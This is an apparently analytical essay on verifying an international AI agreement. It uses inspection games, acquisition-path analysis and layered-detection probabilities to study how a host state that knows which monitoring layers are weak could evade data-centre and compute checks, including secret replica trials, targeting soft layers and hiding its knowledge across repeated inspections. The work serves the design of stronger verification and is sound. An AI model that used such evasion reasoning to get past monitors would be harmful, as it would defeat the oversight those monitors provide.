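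In the second stage, a program lists every path through the network that ends in weapons-usable material and adds up the lengths of the lines in each path. A short path is quick, cheap and easy. The analysts keep the longer paths too, because a path that looks technically unattractive may still make strategic sense.

The third stage is a game between the state and the inspectorate. The state chooses a path or complies, and the inspectorate chooses which measures to use. The table gives the payoffs, where a, b, c, e and f are positive numbers and v is the state's gain from completing a particular path.

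| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | State: 0; inspectorate: 0 | State: −f; inspectorate: −e |
| State follows a path | State: v; inspectorate: −c | State: −b; inspectorate: −a |

The inspectorate's worst outcome is a missed violation, followed by a detected violation and then a false alarm. The state's worst outcome is detection. The gain v is 1 for the shortest path and shrinks in proportion to length, so a path twice as long is worth 0.5. The chance of missing a whole path, β, is the product of the miss probabilities along it, and the state's expected return is

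vβ − b(1 − β).

This has the same form as the return from cheating in Avenhaus's inspection game, except that the gain and the detection probability vary with the path.

Path length and the chance of detection can favor different paths. Suppose one path has a length of 2 and a 10% chance of going undetected, while another has a length of 4 and a 50% chance. If success is worth 1 on the short path and 0.5 on the long one, and detection carries a penalty of 0.4, the expected payoff is 1 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = −0.26 for the short path and 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.05 for the long one. The state would take the slower and more expensive path because the checks on it are weaker.

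A computer then finds a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. Listner and colleagues measure a regime's effectiveness by the inspectorate's payoff at this equilibrium. On their scale, 0% means that the state cheats with no chance of detection, and 100% means that it complies and false alarms almost never occur. By repeating the calculation with different budgets, they can look for the cheapest measures that keep the state compliant.

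Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues (2016), in *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, applied the method to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, using published information. They judged the model useful but suggested improvements. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that the IAEA has since developed. IAEA staff use it to set performance targets for detecting each step on a path, and to work out how often and how intensively they need to inspect to meet those targets.

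### What the state knows about the paths

Both players in the path game use the same miss probabilities, but in practice the state would know several of the model's inputs better than the inspectorate does.

| Input | Who is likely to know it better |
|---|---|
| Which facilities and processes exist | The state, above all for secret ones |
| Difficulty, time and cost of each process | The state, whose engineers would do the work |
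| The value of success and the cost of detection | The state, since these depend on its own aims |
| Miss probabilities at declared facilities | Each side in part: the inspectorate chose the checks, and the state sees how they perform on site |
| Miss probabilities for secret facilities and imports | Each side in part: the state knows what traces the activity leaves, and the inspectorate knows how it searches for them |
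| Cost and choice of inspection measures | The inspectorate |

Listner and colleagues consider most of these inputs relatively easy to obtain, except the probabilities of missing a secret facility or an undeclared import. They had no established model for those probabilities and could only suggest ways to estimate them. A secret facility could be anywhere in the country, and it is unclear which signs would reveal it. The state that built it would know its location and how much power it drew.

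Such knowledge could change the choice of path in the earlier example. Suppose the 10% miss probability on the short path is an average across states, with the check missing everything in one state out of ten and nothing in the rest. A state that knew its check was broken would expect a return of 1 from the short path, twenty times the return from the long one. An inspectorate that relied on the average would see the long path as the main danger and might spend its money there. A performance target would not solve the problem, since a state may know that the checks on some step fall short of their target.

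Path analysis could carry over to AI, because the four kinds of process have close counterparts there. A state could divert declared chips, smuggle in undeclared ones, misuse a declared data centre or build a secret one. But an AI agreement would face a difficulty that Allen, Dreicer and colleagues (2015) met in *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification* when they tried path analysis on weapons themselves.

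In a 2014 exercise, specialists looked for ways to cheat on an imaginary treaty that let each of two nuclear-armed states deploy 500 warheads. One path was to load declared reserve warheads onto declared reserve aircraft, which would raise the number deployed to 660. The treaty allowed both the warheads and the aircraft as long as they stayed in reserve. Because the imaginary states had not agreed on standard verification measures, the participants could not work out detection probabilities for the paths in advance. They could still use the analysis to see where a new measure would help most.

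The exercise also showed that grading paths on time can mislead. The same state may want to deploy many weapons quickly in a crisis but build up slowly and very stealthily in other circumstances. Similarly, a host would know whether it preferred a short burst of secret training or a small run that lasts for years.

### Evidence from tax audits

Nobody can observe how a large sample of states choose between routes to an AI violation, but tax authorities can measure where people cheat. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports on an experiment with a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and deliberately did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

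In Denmark, employers and banks report much of people's income directly to the tax authority, which can compare their figures with the tax return. Other income, such as earnings from self-employment, appears only in the taxpayer's own report. The auditors found that people had failed to declare well under 1% of the income that third parties reported, but roughly 40% of the income that no one else reported. Since third parties report most income, the overall evasion rate was only about 2%, which doesn't show how common evasion was where the checks were weak.

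The letters and the earlier audits support the same explanation. Both led people to declare more self-reported income the next year, but neither changed how much they declared of the income that third parties reported. People were already declaring nearly all of that income, so the threat of an audit could hardly make them declare more.

This is good evidence that cheating is concentrated where detection is unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about host states that privately know where verification is weak. The Danish tax authority knew as well as taxpayers did which income it could cross-check. Most taxpayers also could not choose their route freely. An employee cannot easily turn a salary into unreported earnings, whereas a state planning a secret project can choose the building from the start.

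The penalties also differ, since a taxpayer risks money while a state risks sanctions or the collapse of a treaty. A state might therefore avoid even a route it believes to be weak. The audits were thorough enough to reveal much of the evasion that ordinary checks had missed, an advantage that AI inspectors may lack. Some evasion probably escaped the auditors too, so the true rate for self-reported income may have been higher than 40%.

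### When the host misjudges the weakest layer

The expected minimum assumes that an informed host knows each detection probability exactly. A real host would have to estimate them, and choosing the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to favour one that is too low. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that this applies to decisions in general: the option that looks best will on average turn out worse than it looked, even if every estimate is right on average.

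Their simplest example has three options that are all worth zero, with independent estimates that have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, so someone who picks that option will get, on average, 0.85 less than the estimate.

Suppose that three routes all have a true detection probability of 60%, and that the host's estimates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The host could reach that precision with about 24 trials per route on a perfect replica. The route that looks weakest will seem to have a detection probability of about 51.5%, since 60 − 0.85 × 10 = 51.5. The host will choose that route but will still have a 60% chance of being detected.

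This error makes a cheating host easier to catch, but it also makes cheating more likely. If the deterrence threshold is a 55% chance of detection, a host that knew the true chance was 60% would comply. With estimates this noisy, there is a 67% chance that at least one route appears to fall below the threshold, so a host that took its estimates at face value would usually cheat. The inspector would still catch it 60% of the time, but the regime was meant to prevent the violation.

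A careful host can correct for the curse by combining each estimate with what it believed beforehand, as Smith and Winkler recommend. This pulls extreme estimates back towards the average. If the host thought that the true detection probabilities varied between routes about as much as its estimation errors did, it would move each estimate halfway to the average. The route estimated at 51.5% would then count as roughly 56%, just above the threshold.

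Noise also matters less when the true differences between routes are larger. In a 2007 correction to their figures, Smith and Winkler consider three options whose true values are evenly spaced. The decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time when the gap between neighbours equals one standard deviation of the estimates, 92% when it equals two, and 98% when it equals three.

If a host's estimates have a standard deviation of 10 points, three routes spaced one standard deviation apart could have true detection probabilities of 50%, 60% and 70%. The host would expect a detection probability of about 48% on the route it chose but would face about 53%. It would be too optimistic, but still better off than a host that knew nothing about the routes and picked at random, which would face 60%.

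Sound and broken layers differ by far more than that in the original three-route example, where the chance of detection is either 90% or zero, so a host can learn a lot from very few trials. Suppose it tries each route once on a faithful replica. An alarm proves that the layer is sound, while silence raises the probability that it is broken from 33% to 83%. If the host then takes a route that stayed silent whenever there is one, its average chance of detection falls from 60% to about 31%. Perfect knowledge would lower it only slightly more, to 26.7%.

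## Violations that must pass every layer

Knowledge helps a host so much in the three-route example because each route has only one layer. Many violations would have to pass several layers. A secret training run in a declared data centre might have to get past a power meter, a network tap and the staff who would notice it. An alarm from any of them exposes the project, so one broken layer is not enough for the host.

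### When the averages are right

Each of the three layers from the earlier example detects 90% of violations if sound and none if broken, or 60% on average. If every violation has to pass all three, the product rule gives D = 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%. Working through the possible cases gives the same answer.

| Broken layers | Probability | Chance that at least one layer detects a violation |
|---|---|---|
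| None | 8/27 | 99.9% |
| One | 12/27 | 99% |
| Two | 6/27 | 90% |
| Three | 1/27 | 0% |
| Average over all cases | | 93.6% |

The two answers match exactly because the average of a product equals the product of the averages when the quantities are independent. The host must also face the layers in whatever state they happen to be, without choosing how or when to cheat. If both conditions hold, an inspector that knows only the averages can calculate the correct figure for the whole regime.

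Discovering one broken layer also helps the host much less than it did with separate routes. Suppose the host learns that the network tap is broken but knows only the averages for the other two layers. Its chance of being caught is still 1 − 0.4², or 84%. With one layer per route, the same discovery would have let it cheat without risk.

This is the main argument for layering and Cankaya's answer to the danger of secret trials on replicas. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) also says that the inspector can keep adding layers against a host that needs to stay hidden. In the example, a fourth layer of the same kind on the same route would raise D to 97.4% and a fifth to 99%, although extra routes would weaken the inspector's position.

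The host must succeed on every attempt, as Cankaya also stresses, but this helps the inspector less if the flaws are permanent. A layer that was broken on the first attempt is still broken on the second, so the host's chance of escaping twice in a row is 3.9%. If the state of the layers changed at random between attempts, that chance would be 0.064², or 0.4%. However often the host repeats the violation, its chance of escaping every time never falls below 1/27, or 3.7%, the chance that all three layers are broken.

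The averages fail when the layers are not independent. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, give the correction for two intrusion detectors, programs that look for signs of a break-in on a computer network. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the detectors' average miss probabilities over all attacks, and θ₁ and θ₂ their miss probabilities for one particular attack. The chance that both miss the next attack is

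Q₁Q₂ + cov(θ₁, θ₂).

The covariance is positive if the attacks that are hard for one detector to catch tend to be hard for the other too. It can be positive even if the detectors fail independently against any given attack. In some experiments with different versions of the same program, the covariance was far larger than the product.

In the three-layer example, a shared flaw that broke all three layers at once a third of the time would reduce D to 66.6% without changing any layer's average. If instead exactly one layer were broken at any given time, D would be 99%.

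Littlewood and Strigini also point out that attackers control the mix of attacks. A detector's average performance against last year's attacks may therefore be a poor guide to its performance against next year's.

### Where the host spends its effort

A host can also use money, engineers' time or extra computing to make a layer less likely to detect a violation. Suppose each of three layers detects 60% of violations if the host leaves it alone. One layer is *soft*, meaning that the host's effort would cut its detection probability to zero. The same effort would cut either of the others only to 50%. The host has the resources to work on only one layer, and the inspector does not know which is soft.

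| Host's effort | Chance of escaping all three layers | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% | 93.6% |
| On a layer chosen at random | 1/3 × 16% + 2/3 × 8% = 10.7% | 89.3% |
| On the soft layer | 1 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | 84% |

Average miss rates still give the right chance of escape for a host that guesses which layer is soft. The layer it chooses will miss a violation two-thirds of the time on average, so the violation passes every layer with probability 2/3 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 10.7%. A host that knows which layer is soft escapes 16% of the time, which is 1.5 times as often. If deterring the host takes a detection probability between 84% and 89.3%, it will comply when it has to guess and cheat when it knows.

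The same comparison works for any choice a host might make. Write a for its action, s for the actual state of the layers and M(a, s) for the probability that the whole regime misses the violation. Then

max E[M(a, s)] ≤ E[max M(a, s)],

where the maximum is over the host's actions and E is the average over the possible states. On the left, an ignorant host picks the one action that does best against the average. On the right, an informed host picks the best action in each case, and the average comes afterwards. The reasoning is the same as for the expected minimum, where the action was the choice of route. The difference between the two sides is the *value of information*, which is 5.3 percentage points in the soft-layer example.

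Information has no value to a decision-maker if it could not change the decision. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker choosing between a plan with a 60% chance of success and another with a 30% chance. Suppose that research could change the first figure to 80% or 40%, and the second to 35% or 25%. The attacker would choose the first plan whatever the research found, so the research has no value. Similarly, a host gains nothing from detailed knowledge of its layers if the same layer would be the best one to work on whatever that knowledge showed.

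Whether the host gains more by concentrating its effort on one layer or spreading it depends on how the layers respond. Suppose there are three layers, each with a 40% chance of missing a violation, and the host has six units of effort, each of which raises one layer's miss probability by 10 percentage points. Putting all six into one layer gives a 16% chance of escape (1 × 0.4 × 0.4), while putting two into each gives 21.6% (0.6³). Now suppose a layer's miss probability stays at 40% until the host puts all six units into it, then rises to 100%. Concentrating still gives 16%, but spreading leaves the chance of escape at 6.4% (0.4³), the same as with no effort.

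In general, the host should spread its effort across layers if each added unit multiplies a layer's miss probability by a smaller factor than the unit before, and concentrate it on one layer if the factor grows. Breaking into a secure chip probably favors concentration, because a partial exploit is useless, but partly smoothing a power signal can still help. Knowing which layer is weakest matters most when the host has to concentrate, since a wrong guess may waste all its effort.

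The order in which a saboteur attacks the layers also affects the chance of success. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, analysed a motor controller that receives its readings over three encrypted channels. A saboteur who finds the keys to two of them can feed it false readings. Suppose the saboteur's total effort is enough to try 20% of the possible keys for one channel. If all three channels shared a key, the chance of success would be 20%. With separate keys, the chance is about 1.3% if the saboteur splits the effort equally among the channels, and 2% if the saboteur works on one channel until finding its key and then moves to the next.

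The second method is better because the saboteur can tell immediately when a key is right and stop searching. A host that works on a replica has the same advantage, but a host that tampers with live equipment may never learn whether it has done enough.

Gashi and colleagues also calculated how much more effort it takes to find a second key. A saboteur who accepts a 2% chance of success needs ten times as much effort to find two keys as to find one. For a 20% chance, the saboteur needs about three times as much, and for near certainty only twice as much. Requiring a host to defeat several strong layers can therefore multiply the effort it needs, but several weak layers add much less.

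Some layers also make others harder to evade. MIRI's design encloses groups of server racks in metal, fills the enclosures with radio noise and uses sensors to detect hidden transmitters. A transmitter strong enough to get through the noise is easier for the sensors to pick up. MIRI expects the equipment to cost less than 1% as much as the computers it guards. MIRI would tolerate leaks of a few kilobits per second, since copying a model with 70 billion parameters at five kilobits per second would take more than three years. These are estimates from a three-week literature review, and nobody has yet built the whole system and attacked it.

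A limited budget also makes the layers statistically dependent, because effort the host spends on one is not available for another. Suppose the host knows which of three layers is soft, and each layer misses 100% of violations in the third of cases where it is the soft one and 40% in the rest. An inspector who could record these misses would find that each layer has an average miss probability of 60%. Multiplying the three averages gives the host a 21.6% chance of escape, but the true chance is 16% because the host never weakens two layers at once. When the host chooses whether to cheat at all, the same multiplication can greatly understate the chance of escape.

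### Cheating only when it is safe

In the earlier example, where each layer is either sound or broken, suppose the gain from cheating is four times the penalty, so the deterrence threshold is 80%. An ignorant host expects a detection probability of 93.6% and complies. An informed host knows which layers are sound. If at least one is, its detection probability is at least 90% and it complies. It cheats only when all three are broken, which happens in 1 case out of 27, so the inspector never catches it.

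The chance of detecting a violation if one takes place differs from the chance that an undetected violation takes place, which also depends on how often the host cheats. The table gives both for three thresholds.

| Deterrence threshold | Host | How often it cheats | Chance of detection when it cheats | Chance of an undetected violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Ignorant | Never | – | 0% |
| 80% | Informed | 3.7% of cases | 0% | 3.7% |
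| 92% | Ignorant | Never | – | 0% |
| 92% | Informed | 25.9% of cases | 77.1% | 5.9% |
| 95% | Ignorant | Always | 93.6% | 6.4% |
| 95% | Informed | 25.9% of cases | 77.1% | 5.9% |

The averaged estimate of 93.6% can be badly wrong about the first probability, but it still limits the second. A host that cheated in every case would escape detection 6.4% of the time. Cheating in fewer cases cannot add undetected violations, so a host that can choose only whether to cheat will escape with a violation in at most 6.4% of all cases. This limit no longer applies if the host can also choose a route or work on a soft layer.

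At the highest threshold, the host's knowledge helps the inspector. The ignorant host always cheats, while in about three-quarters of cases the informed host sees that the risk is too high. Brown and Cox make this point about terrorism, where an attacker who can research its options may discover that none is worth trying. In their example, an attacker with full knowledge of both plans would find 28% of the time that neither works. They conclude that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker has this knowledge, since that is the only case in which an attack is not certain.

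That conclusion holds for the number of attacks but not for the number that succeed. Without research, the attacker always chooses the plan with a 60% chance and succeeds 60% of the time. With full knowledge, it attacks 72% of the time and always succeeds. Knowledge makes success more likely in their example because the attacker can choose between two plans. In the three-layer example the host has only one plan, so it can use knowledge to decide not to cheat but not to find a better way to cheat.

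A host willing to wait can also choose when to cheat. If new equipment and new flaws give each of the three layers a fresh one-third chance of being broken every year, there is a 31% chance that all three will be broken in at least one year out of ten. Brown and Cox consider an attacker who waits until the chance of success reaches a certain level, and point out that nobody can say how likely an attack is to succeed without knowing how patient the attacker is. With a 92% threshold, an impatient host would cheat as soon as two layers were broken, after about four years on average, and would escape detection 23% of the time. A host that waited until all three were broken would wait 27 years on average and always escape.

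Such choices create a dependence between the layers' failures among the cases where a violation occurs. The three layers still break independently, and all three are broken in only 1 case out of 27. But a host with an 80% threshold cheats only when all three are broken, so its violations are not a random sample of the cases.

An inspector could badly underestimate the chance of an undetected violation by multiplying averages. Suppose it correctly estimated that the host cheats in 3.7% of cases and that the layers miss 6.4% of violations on average. Multiplying the two gives about 0.24%. The true figure is 3.7%, nearly sixteen times as high, because the host cheats only when the layers would miss it. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, criticise the standard formula for terrorism risk because it multiplies the chance of an attack, its chance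 of success and the damage it would do without accounting for the correlations between them.

A heavier penalty does not solve the problem if broken layers detect nothing, because no penalty can deter a host that has no chance of receiving it. But if each broken layer still caught 5% of violations, the host would have a 14.3% chance of being caught with all three broken, and a penalty just over six times the gain would deter it in every case.

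Bebchuk and Kaplow (1992) study a related problem in ordinary law enforcement in *Optimal Sanctions When Individuals Are Imperfectly Informed About the Probability of Apprehension*. They compare a fine of 500 and a 2% chance of getting caught with a fine of 100 and a 10% chance. The expected fine is 10 either way. But if half the population overestimates the chance by one percentage point and half underestimates it by one, people expect to pay 15 or 5 under the first system, and 11 or 9 under the second. The first system therefore deters the people who underestimate the chance much less than if they knew the expected fine was 10.

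An informed host judges its risk of detection correctly, unlike Bebchuk and Kaplow's offenders, who are mistaken about theirs. A companion paper, *Optimal Sanctions When the Probability of Apprehension Varies Among Individuals*, is closer to the host's situation because some of its offenders really are harder to catch, and the authorities may be unable to tell which. The usual argument for saving on enforcement and imposing the largest possible penalty may then fail. This gives an inspector a reason to spend money on raising detection where it is weakest, even if a severe penalty would make the average detection rate look sufficient.

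Real hosts will not be certain that every layer is broken, and here layering helps again because each added layer is another that might still work. If a host believes that all three layers are broken, and each belief has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, its chance of escaping a given layer is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 91%. Its overall chance of being detected is then 1 − 0.91³, or about 25%. With six layers and the same doubts, it would be 43%, which would deter a host with a threshold of 40% but not one with a threshold of 80%. MIRI suggests adding to such doubts by announcing a minimum sensitivity for the sensors and keeping the true figure secret.

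### The covert-adversary model

Cankaya takes his argument about deterrence from cryptography. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) study parties who want to calculate something together from their private data without showing the data to each other. Cryptographers had usually assumed either a *semi-honest* opponent, which follows the rules but tries to learn secrets from the messages it receives, or a *malicious* one, which may do anything. Protection against malicious opponents was slow and took a lot of computation, so Aumann and Lindell proposed a third kind, the *covert adversary*, which will break any rule but does not want to be caught. They thought this described many companies, politicians and diplomats.

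They measure protection by a *deterrence factor*, ε. If an opponent's strategy lets it cheat successfully with probability p, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε × p. The requirement scales with p because some opponents cheat only occasionally, and no system could catch an opponent half the time if it cheats only 1% of the time. The host that cheats in 1 case out of 27 is an opponent of this kind, so the fair test of a regime is how often it catches the host in that one case.

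Aumann and Lindell achieve their guarantee with random checks. In one of their protocols, the first party prepares several encrypted copies of the calculation, and the second opens all but one, chosen at random, to see whether they are correct. The first party has to prepare the copies before it learns which one will stay closed. A further safeguard splits each piece of the second party's private data into random shares. With k copies and m shares,

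ε = (1 − 1/k)(1 − 2^(1−m)),

which is 50% for three copies and three shares, and about 90% for ten of each. The cheater may know every detail of the protocol, but it cannot know a random choice that the other party has not yet made.

The guarantee has to hold for every opponent, whatever it knows at the start, so the deterrence factor is a minimum over everything a cheater might know, not an average. In the three-layer example, the average detection probability is 93.6%, but the deterrence factor is zero because a host might know that all three layers are broken. In Cankaya's summary of the model, cheating is not worthwhile when the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. This remains true for an informed host if the chance of detection is the one that host faces, not the average.

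The cryptographic guarantee also assumes that the honest parties carry out their checks correctly, and a broken layer does not. In random sampling, for example, if 1% of the devices in a data centre contain forbidden parts, an inspector that examines 300 has a 95% chance of finding at least one. MIRI gives the formula behind this figure, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, on the condition that every examination finds a flaw if there is one. If the inspector's method cannot recognise the forbidden part, examining 3,000 devices would find nothing either. The host may know about this weakness even though random selection prevents it from knowing which devices will be examined.

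Aumann and Lindell also worried about selective cheating. Their first definition let an opponent choose to cheat only when the other parties' private data made the risk worthwhile. A stricter version requires the opponent to decide before learning anything about those data. The host knows about the checks rather than private data, but it has a similar advantage because it can look before deciding whether to cheat. A treaty could hardly make the host decide in advance, because the host runs the building every day and can wait until it finds a weakness.

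The strictest version also denies the cheater any benefit if the others catch it. Aumann and Lindell compare the weaker version to letting a bank robber keep the money after an arrest. Similarly, a state might keep a forbidden AI model even if inspectors detected its training. Its expected return from cheating would be G − DL, and the deterrence threshold would rise from G/(G + L) to G/L. With a penalty four times the gain, the threshold rises from 20% to 25%. With a gain four times the penalty, as in the example with the 80% threshold, even certain detection would not deter the state.

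The protocols must also almost never accuse an honest party. Aumann and Lindell would not readily accept a computer crash as an excuse, since the parties can save their work to disk and continue later. AI inspectors cannot yet be as strict because they cannot always tell a malfunction from a violation.

MIRI calls a system *defence-dominant* when the risk of cheating outweighs the reward. Adding layers cannot guarantee this against an informed host if all of them can break completely, but it makes the exceptions rarer. The chance that every layer is broken falls from 3.7% with three layers to 0.4% with five.

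A flaw shared by several layers, such as one in the chips that Baker and colleagues would use to analyse both network and sensor data, would limit this improvement. Suppose there were a 2% chance of a flaw that broke every layer at once, in addition to each layer's separate risk. The host's chance of a safe opportunity would be 5.6% with three layers, 2.4% with five and still 2% with ten.

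## The inspection game when only the host knows the weak layer

In the examples so far, the host made choices but the inspector's checks were fixed. Real inspectors also choose which buildings to visit and when, and an inspector that suspects a weak layer can send people to check in its place. The host then has to guess where they will go, and the inspector has to guess where the host will cheat.

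### The inspector who gains by announcing

In 1962 the mathematician Melvin Dresher published what was probably the first inspection game. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, he suggested using it to verify a ban on nuclear tests. Dresher's inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods in which the host could cheat, and the host can count the visits. Von Stengel (2016) solves a more general version in *Recursive Inspection Games*. The simplest interesting case of this version has two months and one inspection.

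Suppose an undetected violation is worth 1 to the host, a detected one is worth −1, and an inspector who visits always catches a violation that month. If the inspector always came in the first month, the host could safely cheat in the second, and if the inspector always waited until the second, the host could safely cheat in the first. The inspector's best plan is therefore a *mixed strategy*, a random choice with fixed odds. The inspector should come in the first month with probability one-third and in the second with probability two-thirds.

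A host that cheats in the first month then expects a payoff of 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1, or 1/3. If it waits, it can cheat safely in the second month whenever the inspector has already come, which happens a third of the time, so it again expects 1/3. No other timing gives it more.

In 1966 Michael Maschler took into account that a detected violation is also bad for the inspector, who would have preferred the host to comply. Suppose it is half as bad for the inspector as an undetected one. An inspector that was sure the host would be honest in the first month would save its visit for the second, and the host would then do better to cheat in the first. In the only stable outcome, both sides choose at random. The host cheats in the first month two-thirds of the time, and the inspector's expected loss is 2/3.

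Maschler's solution was *inspector leadership*, in which the inspector publicly commits to a probability of inspecting. Von Stengel imagines a roulette wheel that decides whether to inspect, with a probability the host can verify. The probability of a first-month visit is still 1/3, and so is the host's expected payoff. But cheating in the first month gains the host nothing over waiting, and the inspector could make it strictly worse by raising the probability slightly. The host therefore complies while the inspector has a visit left, and cheats only in the second month, if the inspector used the visit in the first. The inspector's expected loss falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

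The announcement helps because a committed inspector will visit even when it expects to find nothing. The host can't do the same, since a state that has promised to comply can hardly announce how often it will cheat. In their survey *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) conclude that such leadership applies naturally to inspections.

### What the standard models let each side know

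These models allow for some ignorance. Von Stengel's inspector never learns whether the host cheated in a month without a visit, but this doesn't matter because the best odds for the next visit depend only on how many months and inspections remain. The host may not know when the next visit will come, but it knows how many there will be. Avenhaus and Krieger defend this assumption by arguing that the agreement may state the number, or that an operator can work it out by watching or asking colleagues at other facilities.

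The models are much less flexible about the quality of the checks. Von Stengel assumes that an inspection always catches a violation under way. Avenhaus and Krieger allow for misses, but their standard assumption is that every interim inspection has the same miss probability. Some of their models let the probability differ between facilities, but both players still know what it is for each one.

Like Avenhaus's simpler model, these therefore leave no room for a host with private knowledge of a weak layer.

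### Two routes and one inspection team

In a small game, the host can cheat by either of two routes, each guarded by an automatic layer such as a power meter. One layer is broken, and it is equally likely to be either. The inspector can send its one team to either route, and the host cannot see where the team goes before cheating.

| | Team on the host's route | Team on the other route |
|---|---|---|
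| Host's route has the sound layer | 80% | 80% |
| Host's route has the broken layer | 80% | 0% |

If both sides know which layer is broken, the inspector sends the team there. Both routes then detect 80% of violations, so the host's knowledge gives it no advantage.

If neither side knows which route is broken, neither can do better than choosing by coin toss. Half the time the host takes the sound route and faces an 80% chance of detection. The other half it takes the broken route, where the chance is 80% if the team is there and zero if not, for an average of 40%. The overall chance of detection is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40%, or 60%.

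If only the host knows which route is broken, it always takes that route, and the inspector catches it only when the team is there. The chance of detection is 0.5 × 80%, or 40%. The inspector can't improve on this by changing the odds, because it can't tell the routes apart and any rule for placing the team will put the team on the broken route half the time on average.

| Who knows which layer is broken | Detection probability |
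|---|---|
| Both sides, or only the inspector | 80% |
| Neither side | 60% |
| Only the host | 40% |

The averaged estimate for each route is 60% in the last two rows. The fall to 40% has the same cause as the low expected minimum in the earlier three-route example, but the team limits the fall, since an informed host would face no risk without the team.

Host states will often have only a suspicion about which layer is broken. Suppose the host has a signal, such as a test result, that points to the broken layer with probability q, where q is at least 0.5. If the host follows the signal, it takes the broken route with probability q and faces a 40% chance of detection there, and otherwise takes the sound route and faces 80%. The detection probability is therefore

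D = 0.4q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.4q.

The chance of detection is 60% if the host's signal is worthless and 40% if it is perfect. If deterrence requires a 50% chance of detection, the host will cheat once its signal is right more than three-quarters of the time.

A single trial could be enough for the host to identify the broken layer. Say it picks one of the two automatic layers at random and tries a violation once on a faithful replica. If that layer is broken, the replica raises no alarm and the host draws the right conclusion. If the layer is sound, the replica raises an alarm 80% of the time, and the host is wrong only in the other 20%. The host therefore identifies the broken layer 90% of the time, which lowers its chance of being detected from 60% to 44%.

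The inspector can run tests too. If its independent signal is right with probability r and it sends the team where the signal points, the formula becomes D = 0.8 − 0.8q(1 − r). Against a perfectly informed host, a signal that is right three-quarters of the time would bring detection back up to 60%, so the inspector can remove the effect of the host's knowledge on the average without knowing as much as the host.

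A host that suspects the inspector of having such knowledge may be wary of acting on its own evidence of a weakness. *Strategic Inference with a Single Private Sample* (Miehling, Dong and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker that gets one private sample of a target's reward, while the defender knows the true reward but not the sample. A good sample raises the attacker's estimate of the reward, but also of the chance that the defender is guarding the target. For some prior beliefs, the second effect is stronger and the attacker does better to stay away. Similarly, a host whose replica test suggests that a meter is broken may wonder whether the inspector has found the same fault and sent its team there.

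### Repeating the game

If the same two sides meet many times, the host's choices can reveal what it knows. Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns developed the theory of such games between 1965 and 1968, while working on gradual disarmament under a contract with the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Neither side in disarmament talks could be sure what an agreement was worth to it, because neither knew the other's arsenal or weapons-production technology. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Aumann 1995) collects their papers.

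In the basic model of a repeated game with incomplete information, one player knows the true state and the other knows only the probability of each possible state. They play the same game repeatedly, and after every round each learns the other's move, though not necessarily the payoffs. An example in Renault's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (2018) is the two-route game in different units.

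Suppose the host and the inspector play ten rounds, and the host takes the broken route in the first, where it faces a 40% chance of detection. The inspector then sees which route the host took, concludes that the layer there is broken and keeps the team on that route. The chance of detection rises to 80% in each of the other nine rounds, so it averages 76% over all ten. A host that didn't know which layer was broken and chose its route by coin toss would have faced only 60%.

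The informed host does better to behave as if it knew nothing until the last round. In a ten-round game, it can toss a coin in each of the first nine rounds, so that its moves reveal nothing, and use its knowledge in the tenth, when there is no later round in which the inspector could use what it learns. Over T rounds, this plan gives an average detection probability of 0.6 − 0.2/T, which is 50% for two rounds and 58% for ten. No plan does better for the host over two or three rounds, and over longer series any improvement would be small.

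Aumann and Maschler's theorem says how much private knowledge is worth in the long run. Let p be the inspector's belief that route 1 has the broken layer. Consider first a host that ignores what it knows. If the inspector sends the team to route 1 with probability x, the average detection probability is 0.8(1 − p + px) on route 1 and 0.8(1 − x + px) on route 2. The two are equal when x = p, and the value of the game without information is

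u(p) = 0.8(1 − p + p²).

This is 60% when p is one-half and rises to 80% as p approaches 0 or 1, where the inspector knows the answer.

If a host's moves depend on its knowledge, they change the inspector's belief. The host can arrange for that belief to move to several values, as long as they average out to the original one. For instance, it could take the broken route three-quarters of the time in the first round. After seeing that move, the inspector would be 75% confident that the host took the broken route. If the host then ignored its knowledge in later rounds, detection would be u(0.75), or 65%.

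According to the theorem, the informed player's best guaranteed long-run average is the best average it can get by splitting the other player's belief in this way. For a host that wants a low detection probability, this value is given by the highest convex curve that never rises above u. In the two-route game u is already convex, so every split makes detection more likely, and the host does best to reveal nothing. The long-run average detection probability is then 60%, the same as for an ignorant host.

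Renault's proof relies on two facts: the more the host's moves depend on what it knows, the more they shift the belief of an inspector that understands its strategy, and the total amount by which that belief can move is limited. His bound implies that the average detection probability in the two-route game over T rounds is at least 0.6 − 0.8/√T, which is 52% for 100 rounds and 59.2% for 10,000.

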